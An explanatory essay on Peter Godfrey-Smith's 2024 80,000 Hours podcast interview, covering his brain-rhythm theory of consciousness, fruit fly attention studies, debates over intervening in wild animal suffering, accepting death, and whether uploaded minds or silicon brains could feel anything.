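# Peter Godfrey-Smith on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (2024): wild animals, death, conscious machines and the origin of civilisation

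## What is the interview about, and how does Godfrey-Smith think animal minds arose?

*Peter Godfrey-Smith on interfering with wild nature, accepting death* (2024) is episode 203 of The 80,000 Hours Podcast, an interview series from a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work. It came out on 3 October 2024 and lasts 85 minutes. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, talks with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith about his then-new book, *Living on Earth*. They discuss whether people should intervene in the lives of wild animals, whether death is acceptable, whether anyone could upload a human mind to a computer, and why only humans built a technological civilisation. In discussing that last question, they also talk about life on other planets and the early history of oxygen in the atmosphere.

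Godfrey-Smith works on the philosophy of biology and of mind. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026), he was born in Sydney in 1965, taught at Stanford, Harvard, the City University of New York and elsewhere, and has been a professor at the University of Sydney since 2017. He also does fieldwork, and has written papers with biologists on wild octopuses that live close together and throw debris.

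*Living on Earth* is the third book of a trilogy. *Other Minds* (2016) approaches the origins of consciousness through octopuses, and *Metazoa* (2020) widens the subject to animal life. He tells Rodriguez that both books treat the mind as a product of various processes. *Living on Earth* (2024) treats it as a cause and examines what minds do once they exist. He counts mind as one part of living activity, so the book also covers organisms without minds. In Nautilus' *Motion Made Minds* (2024), an interview published three weeks after the podcast, he gives the example of land plants, whose roots turn spreading water into defined rivers. Animals add choice to this history. Some act only from habit, while others can represent the likely results of an action they have never tried and take it for the sake of those results.

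Much of what he says to Rodriguez rests on a theory of felt experience, which he sketches only when she asks why he doubts that uploading would work. A creature has felt experience if there is something it is like to be that creature. He also calls this "sentience" or "consciousness". He set out the theory more fully in a 2023 talk and a 2026 essay. The theory has two parts, and he says he is unsure how they fit together.

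### Acting from a point of view

The first part starts from movement. A sponge or an anemone does very little, but most animals live by controlling the motion of their bodies with muscles and nerves. To do that, an animal has to combine information from its senses, process it, and turn the result into action. It becomes a place where information arrives and behaviour starts. In the Nautilus interview, Godfrey-Smith says this evolution of action produced a point of view, and he calls consciousness a natural, though not inevitable, consequence of living as an animal.

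Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, claims only that this goes some way towards solving the problem. His caution is sensible, because showing that a creature senses, remembers and acts does not yet show that it feels anything. He also thinks that robots with good senses already come fairly close to having these properties. On the podcast he describes them as a matter of organisation, which could exist in many kinds of hardware. Functionalists, who hold that a system has a mind because of how it is organised and what its parts do, could accept all of this. He disagrees with them in the second part, which concerns what nervous systems are physically like.

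### Spikes and rhythms

A nerve cell keeps a voltage across its membrane, with more of some charged particles (ions) on one side than on the other. If enough ions cross and the voltage passes a threshold, the cell fires, producing a sudden electrical pulse, or spike. The spike causes the cell to release small amounts of chemicals onto other cells, which make those cells more or less likely to fire. These are the network interactions of a brain, and nobody doubts their importance.

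Ions also move back and forth across membranes more gently, without bringing a cell to its threshold. Across large numbers of cells, these movements fall into rhythm, producing slower, more diffuse electrical waves that can span much of the brain. An EEG machine detects these waves from outside the skull. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, mainly credits Hans Berger with discovering them.

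Rodriguez asks him whether these brain oscillations are just the result of neurons firing. If the waves were only the combined firing of cells, only the network interactions would matter, and anything that copied the firing would also copy the waves. Godfrey-Smith replies that the point is controversial, but that most of the wave activity does not seem to be a sum of spikes. He says that each process affects the other, and that a full record of which cells fired and when would not be enough to reconstruct the large-scale pattern. He does not discuss one complication, which is that the chemicals one cell releases onto another can also shift ions in the receiving cell without making it fire. A current too weak to cause a spike may therefore still result from network interactions.

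Godfrey-Smith thinks the oscillations help unify experience. Different parts of the brain handle sight, hearing and touch, yet a person has one point of view on the world, and he says on the podcast that this depends partly on rhythms that span the whole brain. He credits others with the idea, naming Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Wolf Singer. In *Living On Earth, Online Notes*, he adds Christof Koch, who set out a neurobiological theory of consciousness with Crick in 1990.

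The best-known version of the idea concerned vision. When you look at a red ball, the brain has to link the redness to the roundness. Singer, Rodolfo Llinás and others argued that a fast rhythm, in the gamma range, links them. In his 2026 essay, Godfrey-Smith describes that proposal as still very controversial. He bases his case on a looser one, that large-scale rhythms allow cells in separate areas to fire in time with each other, and so give the network a platform on which to organise itself.

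He has another argument for the rhythms, which he calls speculative and did not make on the podcast. At any moment one thing may hold your attention, but your mood, your energy, background sounds and the feel of your body all affect how things seem to you. He calls the total an experiential profile. In a brain already full of large-scale rhythms, sights, sounds and moods would all modify those rhythms at once, and he suggests that this kind of activity has the right form to explain experience. This is weak evidence, since a network of spiking cells can also be in a state that depends on many inputs at once. But it does explain why he finds the rhythms more promising than other biological details.

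### The fly experiments

The experimental evidence he relies on most comes from fruit flies, and none of it is in the episode. Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan published the earlier result in 2003. They moved a shape through a fly's field of view, recorded from its brain, and found two responses: a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second, in the "beta" range, and a slower wave. According to Godfrey-Smith, the beta response changed with reward and with the object's shape, but not with how the object was lit against its background. The slower wave did the reverse. In a sleep-like state, the beta response fell sharply but the slower wave did not. The beta response seemed to follow what the fly was attending to.

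Grabowska, Jeans and colleagues (2020) extended this work in *Oscillations in the central brain of Drosophila are phase locked to attended visual features*. They tethered flies inside a wraparound screen and assumed that a fly was attending to an object if it tried to walk towards it. The flies tried to approach large objects and avoid small ones, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Fruit fly offers new insights into attention and sleep* (2020).

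To measure attention in the brain, the team made each object flicker at its own rate. A flickering object drives brain activity at the same rate, and the strength of that activity gives a measure of attention to the object. Researchers had already used the method on people, and *Competing visual flicker reveals attention-like rivalry in the fly brain* describes how an earlier fly study adapted it. Grabowska and her colleagues recorded from the central complex, a region that flies use for visual navigation and decisions. When a large and a small object were both in view, the recordings normally matched the flicker of the large one.

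The researchers then used optogenetics, a technique that switches chosen nerve cells on with light, to activate a reward circuit and so link reward with the small object. The flies became more likely to attend to that object. The beta rhythm is faster than the flicker, but its timing locked onto the flicker of whichever object the fly was attending to, and it locked onto the small object's flicker when that object became attractive.

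The word "reward" may make the manipulation sound more specific than it was. In *Entschlüsselung von neuronalen Mechanismen der Steuerung von Aufmerksamkeit im zentralen Nervensystem*, a project summary for her German funder, the DFG, Grabowska describes the same circuit as involved in arousal and aggression. *Balancing Prediction and Surprise*, a review of this line of work, calls it an arousal system. But a general rise in arousal would not by itself explain the striking part of the result, which is that the rhythm locked onto one object and not the other.

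When the experimenters switched on a circuit in the flies, both attention and the rhythm changed. This could be because the rhythm helps to produce attention, because attention produces the rhythm, or because the circuit drives the two separately. Godfrey-Smith concedes in 2026 that the fly work is less convincing than a direct manipulation of the oscillations would be. He points to human studies that come closer to this, in which experimenters used an electrical device on the scalp to make a slow brain rhythm more synchronized, and people did better on memory tasks. But someone can remember more without any difference in whether, or how, they feel.

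Evidence that an animal attends to something also doesn't establish that the animal experiences it. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, a review of the evidence across species, leaves open the possibility that the fly experienced the object it attended to. It also discusses whether the 20–30 Hz activity might reflect an automatic sorting of things to approach from things to avoid, which could have evolved. The recordings so far cannot rule that out.

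### By-products and flickering lights

Many neuroscientists think that the oscillations do little or nothing for the mind. Nerve cells may oscillate simply because of how they are built, and nearby oscillators tend to synchronise, as pendulum clocks do. On this view, brain waves are a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. In a milder version of this view, the oscillations keep the brain's activity within bounds, which is why they differ between sleep, waking and anaesthesia, but they contribute nothing to what a person feels.

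Even jellyfish-like animals have the rhythms in a simple form, which might seem to support the sceptics. Godfrey-Smith answers that the links between rhythms and states such as sleep and attention are widespread too. Researchers find them in flies, bees and octopuses, whose brains are built very differently from ours. This counts against the idea that the rhythms are an accident of one kind of brain. It is much weaker evidence against the milder view, because a brain that used rhythms to manage its own activity would also show different rhythms when it slept, woke or concentrated.

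Ned Block, a philosopher of mind who also suspects that biology matters to consciousness, raised a different objection with him. Modern electric lights flicker, which might be expected to affect the brain's rhythms. If those rhythms matter so much to experience, why doesn't lighting disturb experience in some obvious way? Godfrey-Smith reported the objection in his 2023 talk and called it a good question, but said no more about it.

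The fly experiments make the objection harder to dismiss, because flicker-tagging works only if flicker in the world shows up in the brain. One reply is that strobe lights do affect people, and can set off seizures in some. Another is that the flicker did not replace the flies' own beta rhythm, which continued at its faster rate and adjusted its timing. Perhaps ordinary lighting flickers too fast or too weakly to do more than that. But someone would have to show this, and until then Block's question counts against giving the rhythms a large role.

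### Which animals feel anything?

If felt experience depends partly on something that nearly all nervous systems do, many animals are candidates for it. Godfrey-Smith does not conclude that they are all conscious. He thinks felt experience arose gradually, a view that also comes from his other work and not from the podcast.

He separates a weak form of gradualism about consciousness from a strong one. Under weak gradualism, a sharp line separates animals with no experience from animals with a minimal amount, and all differences of degree lie above it. Under strong gradualism, there is no such line, and some animals are neither clearly conscious nor clearly not. He thinks the strong form is likely, for an evolutionary reason. If consciousness evolved gradually, that suggests it is present to different degrees in living animals, but doesn't prove it, because the in-between forms could all have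 died out.

In the 2023 talk he says an octopus has about 500 million neurons, a third of them in the brain. A fly's brain has around 200,000, and *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, has a few thousand at most. All three animals have large-scale rhythms of some kind. Octopuses and flies also sleep, can be anaesthetised and pay attention to things, so the case for them rests on much more than the rhythms. Even so, he puts earthworms and many insects in a possible grey area. He excludes plants and bacteria because they have no nervous system, and he thinks present-day computers lack the right hardware.

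Jellyfish are a difficult case for the theory. In his 2026 essay, Godfrey-Smith asks how the rhythms can have a role in consciousness if animals that are probably not conscious have them. A gradualist can answer that a simple rhythm in a simple animal may amount to very little experience, or to something short of it. The first part of the theory also helps answer the objection, since a jellyfish has less of a point of view than a fly. But if an animal that shows the rhythm and seems to feel nothing can always be treated as a case of faint experience, it is hard to say what observation would count against the theory.

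Gradualism also creates a problem for a common rule in ethics, that a creature deserves moral consideration if and only if it is sentient. It is unclear how to apply the rule to creatures that are only borderline sentient. Godfrey-Smith raised this problem in 2023 without solving it, and he mostly avoids it on the podcast. When he and Rodriguez discuss wild animals, he says that his main argument about their lives applies mostly to mammals, birds and other animals with complex nervous systems, and that he does not know how much further it extends.

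## Should people intervene to reduce the suffering of wild animals?

Wild animals go hungry, catch diseases and kill each other, and many die soon after birth. Some philosophers think people should reduce this suffering if they can do so safely. People might let a species die out if most of its members have bad lives, or change animals so that they stop hunting or have fewer young. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Godfrey-Smith opposes both and says he would keep the bad parts of wild nature along with the good. He wants people to protect habitats and to rewild, which means restoring habitats and letting wild animals and natural processes return.

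He also wants people to give habitat protection a higher priority. In Writer's Voice's *Interview Transcript-Peter Godfrey-Smith* (2024), he says that climate change has pushed habitat loss out of public discussion, although people could make progress on either problem without the other. Local action also works well for habitats, because a country that preserves its own forests still has them if its neighbours do nothing.

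### Farms and the wild

Godfrey-Smith calls his approach to animal ethics welfarism, which judges how people treat animals by how well each individual animal's life goes. In his online notes, he says he shares the utilitarian's concern with how animals feel but does not think that benefits to some animals can justify harming another. Kantians also focus on the individual, but they value an animal's autonomy, while a welfarist can accept people controlling animals whose lives are peaceful and good. Philosophers usually use the term "welfarism" differently. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, defines it as the view that something is good only if it is good for somebody.

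The approach fits farms best. In *Food and Farming*, Godfrey-Smith (2022) points out that farmers bring animals into existence, control how they live and then kill them. Because farmers are responsible for the whole life, he thinks we should ask whether the whole life was good enough. A hunter has a smaller part in a wild animal's life, because the animal would have died anyway and the hunter only determines when and how.

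Godfrey-Smith admits in his notes that welfarism does not yet offer a way to decide what to do when the welfare of one animal clashes with that of another, which happens all the time in the wild. If a fox catches a rabbit, the fox eats and the rabbit dies, and welfarism does not settle whether people should step in. He tells Writer's Voice that he avoids asking whether the rabbit has a right to live or the fox a right to hunt, because he thinks of rights as useful political inventions, not as part of nature.

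Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who thinks justice extends to animals, doubts that any wilderness remains. In *A Peopled Wilderness* (2022), an essay in The New York Review of Books, she argues that people already control the places where wild animals live. Governments run reserves, keep out poachers and spray against tsetse flies, and human noise, plastic and lights affect animals in the sea and air. She concludes that people should prevent starvation and disease among these animals when they can.

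Running a reserve is still very different from deciding everything that happens to a pig. But rewilding makes Nussbaum's point harder to avoid. In *Food and Farming*, Godfrey-Smith says people are in one sense responsible for an outcome if they made a difference to whether it happened. People who restore a forest make a difference to which animals will live there and how many, so they are intervening too, and it is fair to ask whether those animals will have good lives.

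### Adding up the hours

Part of Godfrey-Smith's answer is that wild animals have better lives than many philosophers suppose. He says people who discuss the subject focus on predators and forget that animals also lie in the sun and enjoy company. Shortly before the interview, he spent time in central Australia with thousands of wild budgerigars, which flew about and yelled at each other all day and did not seem afraid of the birds of prey nearby. He thought they were having a fantastic time. But a visitor would not see the birds that had died in the nest.

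Godfrey-Smith came to think that it is confused, even in principle, to ask whether the good in wild animals' lives outweighs the bad. A person may struggle for years, achieve something that matters to them, and say at the end that they wouldn't change a thing. It would be a mistake to judge that life by scoring one hour at +4, the next at −2 and the next at −1, and adding up the scores. He thinks the same may be true of some animals.

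The table gives made-up scores for six stages in the lives of three birds.

| Bird | Scores, in order | Total | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3, −2, −1, +1, +2, +4 | +1 | Goes hungry and loses fights, then wins a nest and raises chicks |
| B | +4, +2, +1, −1, −2, −3 | +1 | Has an easy youth, then loses its nest and chicks |
| C | −3, −2, −1, +1, +2, +4 | +1 | Goes hungry and loses fights, gives up on nesting, then happens on plenty of food |

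All three lives have the same total, but many people would say that A had a better life than B. We could try to account for this by giving later stages more weight. If we multiply the first score by one, the second by two and so on, A gets 28 and B gets −21. But C also gets 28, because it has the same scores as A in the same order. So if A's life was better than C's because A's struggles led to its success, no formula based only on the scores and their order can be right.

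J. David Velleman makes this argument about people in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), and Godfrey-Smith's notes cite him. Velleman imagines a politician who toils for years and then either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires. The politician might be just as happy at each moment in one life as in the other. But winning the election rewards the earlier struggle, whereas winning the lottery makes it pointless.

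Godfrey-Smith's example for animals is a pair of birds he watched raise their young near his home. They had to fight off two aggressive parrots of another species, and according to his notes they also fought other birds while setting up their nest in a tree hollow. If we count only the bad hours, we miss that the birds were fighting in order to raise their young.

This shows that a life can be good even if its bad hours outweigh its good ones, but not that wild animals' lives are good. The same reasoning can also make a life worse, since a struggle that success would have redeemed can be a waste if it fails. The birds seem to have been cockatoos, which cannot breed without a hollow (University of Melbourne, *Cockatoos and rainbow lorikeets battle for nest space as the best old trees disappear*). A eucalypt can take 150 years or more to form a large enough one. When one pair wins a hollow,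 another pair may have fought for it and lost its chance to breed.

Rodriguez is not sure that the argument works even for people. She has had depression, and part of her thinks that hard times have helped her grow. But she wouldn't wish depression on a child of hers. She suspects that people tell themselves their suffering was worthwhile because it helps them cope, not because it is true. Godfrey-Smith replies that bad experiences are still bad, and that he only thinks a brief period of great significance can sometimes outweigh them. He finds little good to say about depression, which makes it harder to do the things that might have made up for it. The same goes for an animal with a painful disease or injury that stops it from feeding or breeding.

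### Do an animal's moments add up to anything?

Velleman does not think his argument applies to animals. He ends the essay by considering a cow, which he assumes cannot think of itself as existing through time. If so, it cannot care whether its life gets better or worse. Velleman also thinks that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that cannot care about it. He concludes that a cow can be well or badly off at a given moment, but that its moments have no total value, not even zero.

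If Velleman is right, the birds' success did not make up for their fights, and nobody could say that a bird's life was bad overall either. But his view weakens Godfrey-Smith's argument more than the case for intervening, because a bird in pain is still badly off at that moment, which gives us a reason to help it.

Godfrey-Smith could reply that Velleman underrates animals. In his notes, Godfrey-Smith cites an experiment in which cuttlefish delayed gratification, so some animals can act for the sake of a later good. This is much less than caring about how your life goes as a whole, but for the nesting birds it may be enough that they were trying to raise their chicks and succeeded.

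Velleman's rule about caring also seems too strict. A newborn baby cannot think about its life as a whole, but a week of comfort is surely better for it than a week of pain. This seems just as true of a baby who will die young, so Velleman could not easily explain it by saying that the baby will later be able to think about its life.

### Small animals that die young

Because Godfrey-Smith mostly limits his argument about achievement to animals with complex nervous systems, it leaves out most animals. The estimates in his notes give some idea of the numbers:

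- Wild mammals, most of them very small, outnumber livestock by about eighteen to one.
- There are 50 billion wild birds by one estimate and 100 billion by another, compared with about 25 billion farmed birds.
- Fish farms and other kinds of aquaculture produced between 250 and 408 billion animals in 2018, of which 59 to 129 billion were vertebrates.

Wild fish and insects are far more numerous still. Many species produce huge numbers of young, most of which die early. Jeff McMahan notes in *The Moral Problem of Predation* (2015) that in some species only about 1 percent of those born reach adulthood. A fish that dies two days after hatching has no time to achieve anything, and if it felt pain, nothing came later to make up for it. Godfrey-Smith mentions on the podcast that philosophers worry about animals that produce thousands of young with no chance of surviving, but he doesn't say what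 his own view implies about them.

We don't know whether there is more suffering than enjoyment in nature. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used a model of evolution to argue that there probably is. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in the model, and the corrected version left the question open. We also don't know whether very young or simple animals feel anything. But if they do, Godfrey-Smith needs a different reason for thinking their lives are worth preserving.

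### Kinship and gratitude

He also has a reason for preserving wild nature that does not depend on how well each animal's life goes. Humans are one part of a long history of animal evolution, and we now have the power to affect the rest of it. He thinks it would be ungrateful to let its richness disappear, and that letting other species go extinct fails to recognise our kinship with them. He tells Writer's Voice that this line of thought is "somewhat vague and difficult".

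Kinship and gratitude are better reasons for preserving species than for leaving individual animals to suffer. People usually try to help their relatives when they are in pain. It is also unclear why we should be grateful to evolution, which didn't produce us on purpose. Rodriguez says the idea appeals to her, but that if some wild animals would choose to be human given the choice, it seems "a bit rich" for humans to keep things as they are out of gratitude.

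McMahan agrees that a species can have value in itself, but thinks that suffering can matter more. He imagines a nearly extinct predator that eats only the people in one remote area. Those people would surely be justified in killing the last of these animals to protect themselves, even though the species would disappear. McMahan argues that if human suffering can outweigh the value of a species, animal suffering can too.

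### Should people stop predators?

McMahan argues that we have a reason to reduce predation because suffering is bad for the animal that suffers, whether a human or a tiger causes it. Predators also deprive their prey of the good lives they might have had. He accepts that other considerations can outweigh this reason. He suggests that people could sterilise predators so that some species gradually die out, or one day alter predators' genes so that their descendants eat plants.

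The obvious objection is that without predators there would soon be too many plant-eaters, and they would die slowly of hunger and disease. Lori Gruen, a philosopher who writes about animal ethics, argues that interventions so often cause havoc that it may be best to leave predators alone. McMahan quotes her and accepts that this is a strong objection to almost any intervention today. But ecologists may eventually learn to intervene safely, for example by sterilising some plant-eaters with chemicals to keep their numbers down. If so, he thinks we should try to speed up that research.

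McMahan also thinks that some decisions about predators cannot wait. On an island in Lake Superior, inbreeding was reducing the wolf population, and three ecologists wanted to bring in new wolves to limit the number of moose. McMahan concedes that without wolves the moose might multiply and starve. But if people could control their numbers by sterilising some of them, he sees little reason to subject every future generation of moose to wolves.

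Godfrey-Smith agrees with Gruen, but in the book he did not want to rely on her objection, because people might one day be sure that an intervention would work. He gives the objection more weight when Rodriguez asks about real interventions. He says Australians have repeatedly introduced new animals for reasons that seemed sensible, and it has pretty much always been a mistake. This is good evidence against releasing new species, but weaker evidence against vaccines or contraceptives, which don't reproduce.

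Nussbaum's position lies between theirs. She rejects McMahan's idea of engineering predation out of existence because it does not respect predators and would cause chaos, but she still thinks predation is a problem. She approves of a sanctuary near Wellington, New Zealand, where a high fence keeps out rats and cats but lets birds fly in and out. She admits that the rats and cats may kill other small animals outside the fence instead.

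Godfrey-Smith himself objects that an animal saved from a predator will still die of something else. He would prefer being eaten by a crocodile or a shark to many deaths from disease. This objection matters a lot if we care only about how animals die. But McMahan also cares about the life an animal loses, so he can say that an animal that escapes a wolf and lives three more good years has gained something, even if its death is no easier.

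### Disease

Rodriguez answers that some deaths are worse than others, and that people could try to prevent the worst ones. Godfrey-Smith had earlier asked her about flattening life out, with fewer terrible periods but also fewer wonderful ones. She would accept some of that for a child of hers, but would rather remove only the worst parts. Velleman thinks a person could reasonably prefer either a life of great joys and sorrows or one of steady contentment, even if both had the same total well-being, so his argument doesn't settle which is better.

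Rodriguez gives disease as an example of something bad that people could remove without losing anything good. Godfrey-Smith thinks removing it would be very hard, but he struggles to see a downside. If people found a way to greatly reduce viruses in humans and could easily extend it to wild animals, he says that would be "not a bad idea". Nussbaum thinks this is less far-fetched than it sounds, since wildlife refuges already routinely try to prevent disease.

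This brings him closer to Rodriguez than his opening position suggests. If he would support a safe way of reducing disease, he cannot object to intervention simply because it interferes with nature. His point about replacing one death with another also supports Rodriguez's case, because he thinks many diseases are worse than predators. But he doesn't discuss what happens to the animals that survive. If there are too many for the food supply, some will starve, as they might if people removed the predators. A disease programme might therefore have to limit births as well.

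### Would you come back as a wild animal?

Rodriguez also asks whether humans should feel free to expand at the expense of wild animals. She imagines being a soul that could be born as a human or as a random wild animal, and says she would choose to be human. Godfrey-Smith can't dismiss the thought experiment, because he uses a similar one to judge farms. He asks whether you would rather be reincarnated as a particular kind of animal or not come back at all. He would rather not come back than be a factory-farmed pig or chicken, but would happily be a cow on a humane farm.

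Godfrey-Smith accepts in *Food and Farming* that the test is vague, since it is unclear what sort of mind you would have if you came back as a pig. But he gets the same answer about factory farms however he fills in the details, and he had not met anyone with a definite opposite reaction.

He finds Rodriguez's question harder. He asks whether she means a human from any time in history, and she says she means now, since she would not have wanted to be born in feudal Europe. He decides he would probably rather be a person alive today than a random wild mammal, though he isn't sure whether this is just because human life is familiar to him.

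However, her question differs from his, because you can prefer to be a human and still think that a mouse has a life worth living. To apply his test to wild animals, she would have to ask whether he would rather come back as a random wild mammal or not at all, and neither of them asks this. The answer might depend on whether we count every mammal born, including those that die in their first week, or only those that grow up.

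### What if nature is worse than he thinks?

Near the end of the discussion, Rodriguez asks Godfrey-Smith what he would do if research showed that many species had terrible lives and people had practical ways to help. He says the findings could be so grim that people might reasonably decide to transform nature radically and have less of it. This is a large concession, because his support for preserving nature then depends partly on facts nobody yet knows.

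Those findings are hard to specify. If he is right that good and bad hours can't be added together, researchers can't simply look for a negative total. But he can condemn factory farms without a total, because the lives there are bad enough that the answer seems clear. Researchers could find out what wild animals die of, how long they take to die, and how many live long enough to breed. They could also look for signs of pain and pleasure in the species that die youngest, which his argument about achievement does not cover.

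Both of them think it would be good to learn more about wild animals' lives. But people who rewild land now will bring more wild animals into existence before that research is done. Unless kinship and gratitude are enough to justify rewilding, the rewilders are betting that those animals will have lives worth living.

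## Is death acceptable, and could uploading a mind avoid it?

Godfrey-Smith's sense of kinship with other animals also shapes how he thinks about his own death. He tells Rodriguez that "desirable" is too strong a word for death. He likes life, doesn't want to die soon and doesn't expect to welcome death when it comes. But when he looks at living things as a whole, he thinks it is fine that they pass in and out of existence, each taking up a slot for a while that others can fill later.

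### Is there less to lose than we think?

Part of this view comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that there is less of an enduring self than we suppose. In one thought experiment, surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and both people wake up with your memories and character. They can't both be you, because they are two people, and neither has a better claim to be you. Yet each has everything you would want from ordinary survival. Parfit concluded that what matters is having the right links of memory, intention and character, rather than being the same person. These links come in degrees, and you have more of them with yourself tomorrow than with yourself in forty years. He wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his view.

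Rodriguez says this idea brought her closest to accepting death. Godfrey-Smith basically agrees with Parfit, but he also wants a positive reason to feel close to other lives. The matter in our bodies came from very different things and will pass into other things after we die, and this recycling connects all life on Earth. In his notes to the book's last chapter, Godfrey-Smith quotes an 1865 Walt Whitman poem that asks the earth to absorb the soldiers killed in battle and breathe them out centuries later.

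This may make us gladder that others will live, but few people fear death because they want their atoms to stay together. Thomas Nagel, whom the notes cite as an opponent of Parfit, thinks death is a much greater loss. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he suggests that a person may be whatever underlies their mental life, probably their brain. He also says he would always choose another week of life over dying in five minutes, and infers that he would be glad to live forever.

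In his notes, Godfrey-Smith points to a reply based on Bernard Williams's essay on the tedium of immortality. Williams discusses a fictional woman who has been 42 for three hundred years and is so bored that she stops taking the elixir that keeps her alive. He argues that anyone whose character stayed the same would eventually run out of things worth doing. If their character changed enough to prevent this, it is unclear why they should care now about the person they would become. So Nagel might want another week now and still not want one after a thousand years, though this is little comfort to someone dying at eighty who isn't bored.

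Rodriguez questions whether the number of slots is limited. If birth rates fall and the population stops growing, people who live longer may not keep anyone else out. Godfrey-Smith doesn't reply to this on the podcast, although she thinks he grants it in the book. She adds that uploading could also create more slots. Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer program so that the person, or a version of them, lives on there. Uploads would need machines and electricity, which would limit their number, though the limit might be very high.

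Parfit's view makes it easier to count an upload as survival, because a program could have your memories and character without your brain. But if the program felt nothing, nobody would be there to enjoy the extra years, and Godfrey-Smith doubts whether it would feel anything.

### Can a program contain a brain rhythm?

Godfrey-Smith accepts that a computer can copy the network interactions of a brain fairly well. In his 2026 essay, he says that a computer can give these interactions a kind of physical reality, not just represent them. He doesn't think this is true of the large-scale rhythms that, in his view, help unify experience.

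A program could store the voltage across one patch of cell membrane as a number that goes from −70 to −68 to −66 and back, while another number does the same for the patch next to it. You could use these numbers to work out how a real rhythm would go, but no charged particles are moving back and forth. The two numbers could also be far apart in the computer's memory, whereas the two patches of membrane affect each other partly because they are close together. Godfrey-Smith says that a machine with real rhythms would need parts whose sizes and shapes affected those rhythms, and something resembling cell membranes.

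However, a simulated spike is also just a number in an ordinary computer's memory. If the numbers for the rhythm change the numbers for the spikes, the simulated rhythm has real effects inside the machine too. Godfrey-Smith needs to explain why the spikes in such a program would be real enough while the rhythms would not. He could say that firing is a simple event that many kinds of hardware can reproduce, whereas a rhythm is spread through space. But he would still have to show that this matters to feeling.

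A simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet, but a calculator that works out 2 + 2 does add. Whether a simulated mind would feel anything depends on whether feeling is more like wetness or more like addition. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, point out that weather models capture a storm's size, speed and eye even though computers work in discrete steps and the atmosphere does not. They conclude that anyone who finds a difference between brains and computers must also show that it matters to consciousness.

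### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

Functionalists have a well-known argument that the hardware does not matter. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an early version in 1980, and the philosopher David Chalmers later developed it in detail:

1. Take a conscious person and replace one brain cell with a silicon device that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
2. The neighbouring cells get the same signals as before, so the person talks and acts as usual.
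3. Do this for every other cell. The person now has a silicon brain and still claims to be conscious.
4. If the person's experience has gone, either it vanished when one particular cell was swapped, or it faded while the person went on describing bright colours as if nothing had changed.
5. Both of these seem very unlikely, so the silicon brain is conscious.

When Rodriguez raises this argument on 80,000 Hours, Godfrey-Smith asks what the devices do. People usually imagine relays that add up their inputs and then either fire or don't. A brain built from these would have no large-scale rhythms, and because those rhythms affect when cells fire, it would work differently, so the second step fails.

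A defender of the argument could imagine a better device that leaks ions as a real cell does and affects its neighbours' electrical state. Godfrey-Smith says he doesn't know enough to rule this out. But a brain made of these devices would physically have the rhythms, so even if it were conscious, that would not show that a program on an ordinary computer could be conscious.

In his 2023 talk, Godfrey-Smith makes a more basic objection, which he credits to the philosopher Rosa Cao. He denies that a device made of different material could do exactly the same thing as a cell. Two systems can only be more or less similar in what they do, and how similar they are depends on how closely you look. A replacement might take a millisecond longer, or the person might lift an arm a millimetre higher. These differences add up as the replacements continue, and experience could change a little at first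 and then a lot.

Suppose each silicon cell is a tenth of a millisecond slower than the cell it replaces. A signal that passes through 50 of them arrives 5 milliseconds late, while one that passes through 10 arrives 1 millisecond late. If the two signals used to arrive together, they now arrive 4 milliseconds apart, which is a tenth of a cycle for a rhythm that repeats 25 times a second.

Cao gives many examples of what a replacement neuron would have to copy, including nitric oxide, a chemical signal that passes through cell membranes. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, says a silicon cell would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, adds blood flow and the brain's supporting cells, and suspects that only another living neuron could do everything a neuron does.

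### Is a close copy good enough?

Chalmers answered Godfrey-Smith at the 2023 talk by pointing to a passage in his own book *The Conscious Mind*. Brains are noisy, so the same cell in the same situation could produce a range of results. If the silicon cell's result falls within that range, the real cell could have done the same thing, and Chalmers thinks that is as good a copy as anyone could ask for.

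Godfrey-Smith replied that comparing single operations misses how a brain changes over time. Neurons change as they work and don't respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice, so the rules a copy is supposed to follow keep changing, and the effects of small differences build up. He also counts the noise as part of how living systems work.

This is a good reason to doubt that a silicon copy would stay the same as the original. But if chance events in your brain had gone differently last year, your brain would be different today and you would still be conscious. A copy could likewise come to differ from the original without losing its experience. Godfrey-Smith's objection removes an argument that biology can't matter, but he accepts that it doesn't show that biology does matter.

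Ned Block objects to the replacement argument for a different reason. He thinks that even if the person's behaviour stayed exactly the same, it begs the question to assume that their experience must too. Schwitzgebel similarly points out that after a perfect replacement, the person would claim to be conscious whether or not they were. Godfrey-Smith more or less agrees with Block, but prefers not to grant that behaviour would be unchanged.

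That choice helps him against Klatzmann and Doerig. They argue that if a silicon brain processes information exactly as a living one does, no experiment could show that it lacks consciousness, because experiments on consciousness depend on what people report or do. In their example, researchers stimulated electrodes in the visual part of a blind patient's brain, and knew that the patient saw simple shapes or flashes only because the patient told them. But if biology changes what a brain can do, experiments can look for that change.

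But this defence doesn't fit so well with what Godfrey-Smith says about simulations. A program that included the rhythms and accurately calculated their effects on the spikes might talk and act very much like the original person. Godfrey-Smith would still say that it lacked real rhythms, and it is hard to see how anyone could test whether that affected what it felt.

### What he rules out

Godfrey-Smith tells Rodriguez that he doesn't think there will ever be digital minds, because a program on an ordinary computer would lack too much of what brains do. But he thinks people might one day build a wholly artificial mind from other materials, if its hardware had both network interactions and something like brain rhythms. He thinks this is further away than people often suppose.

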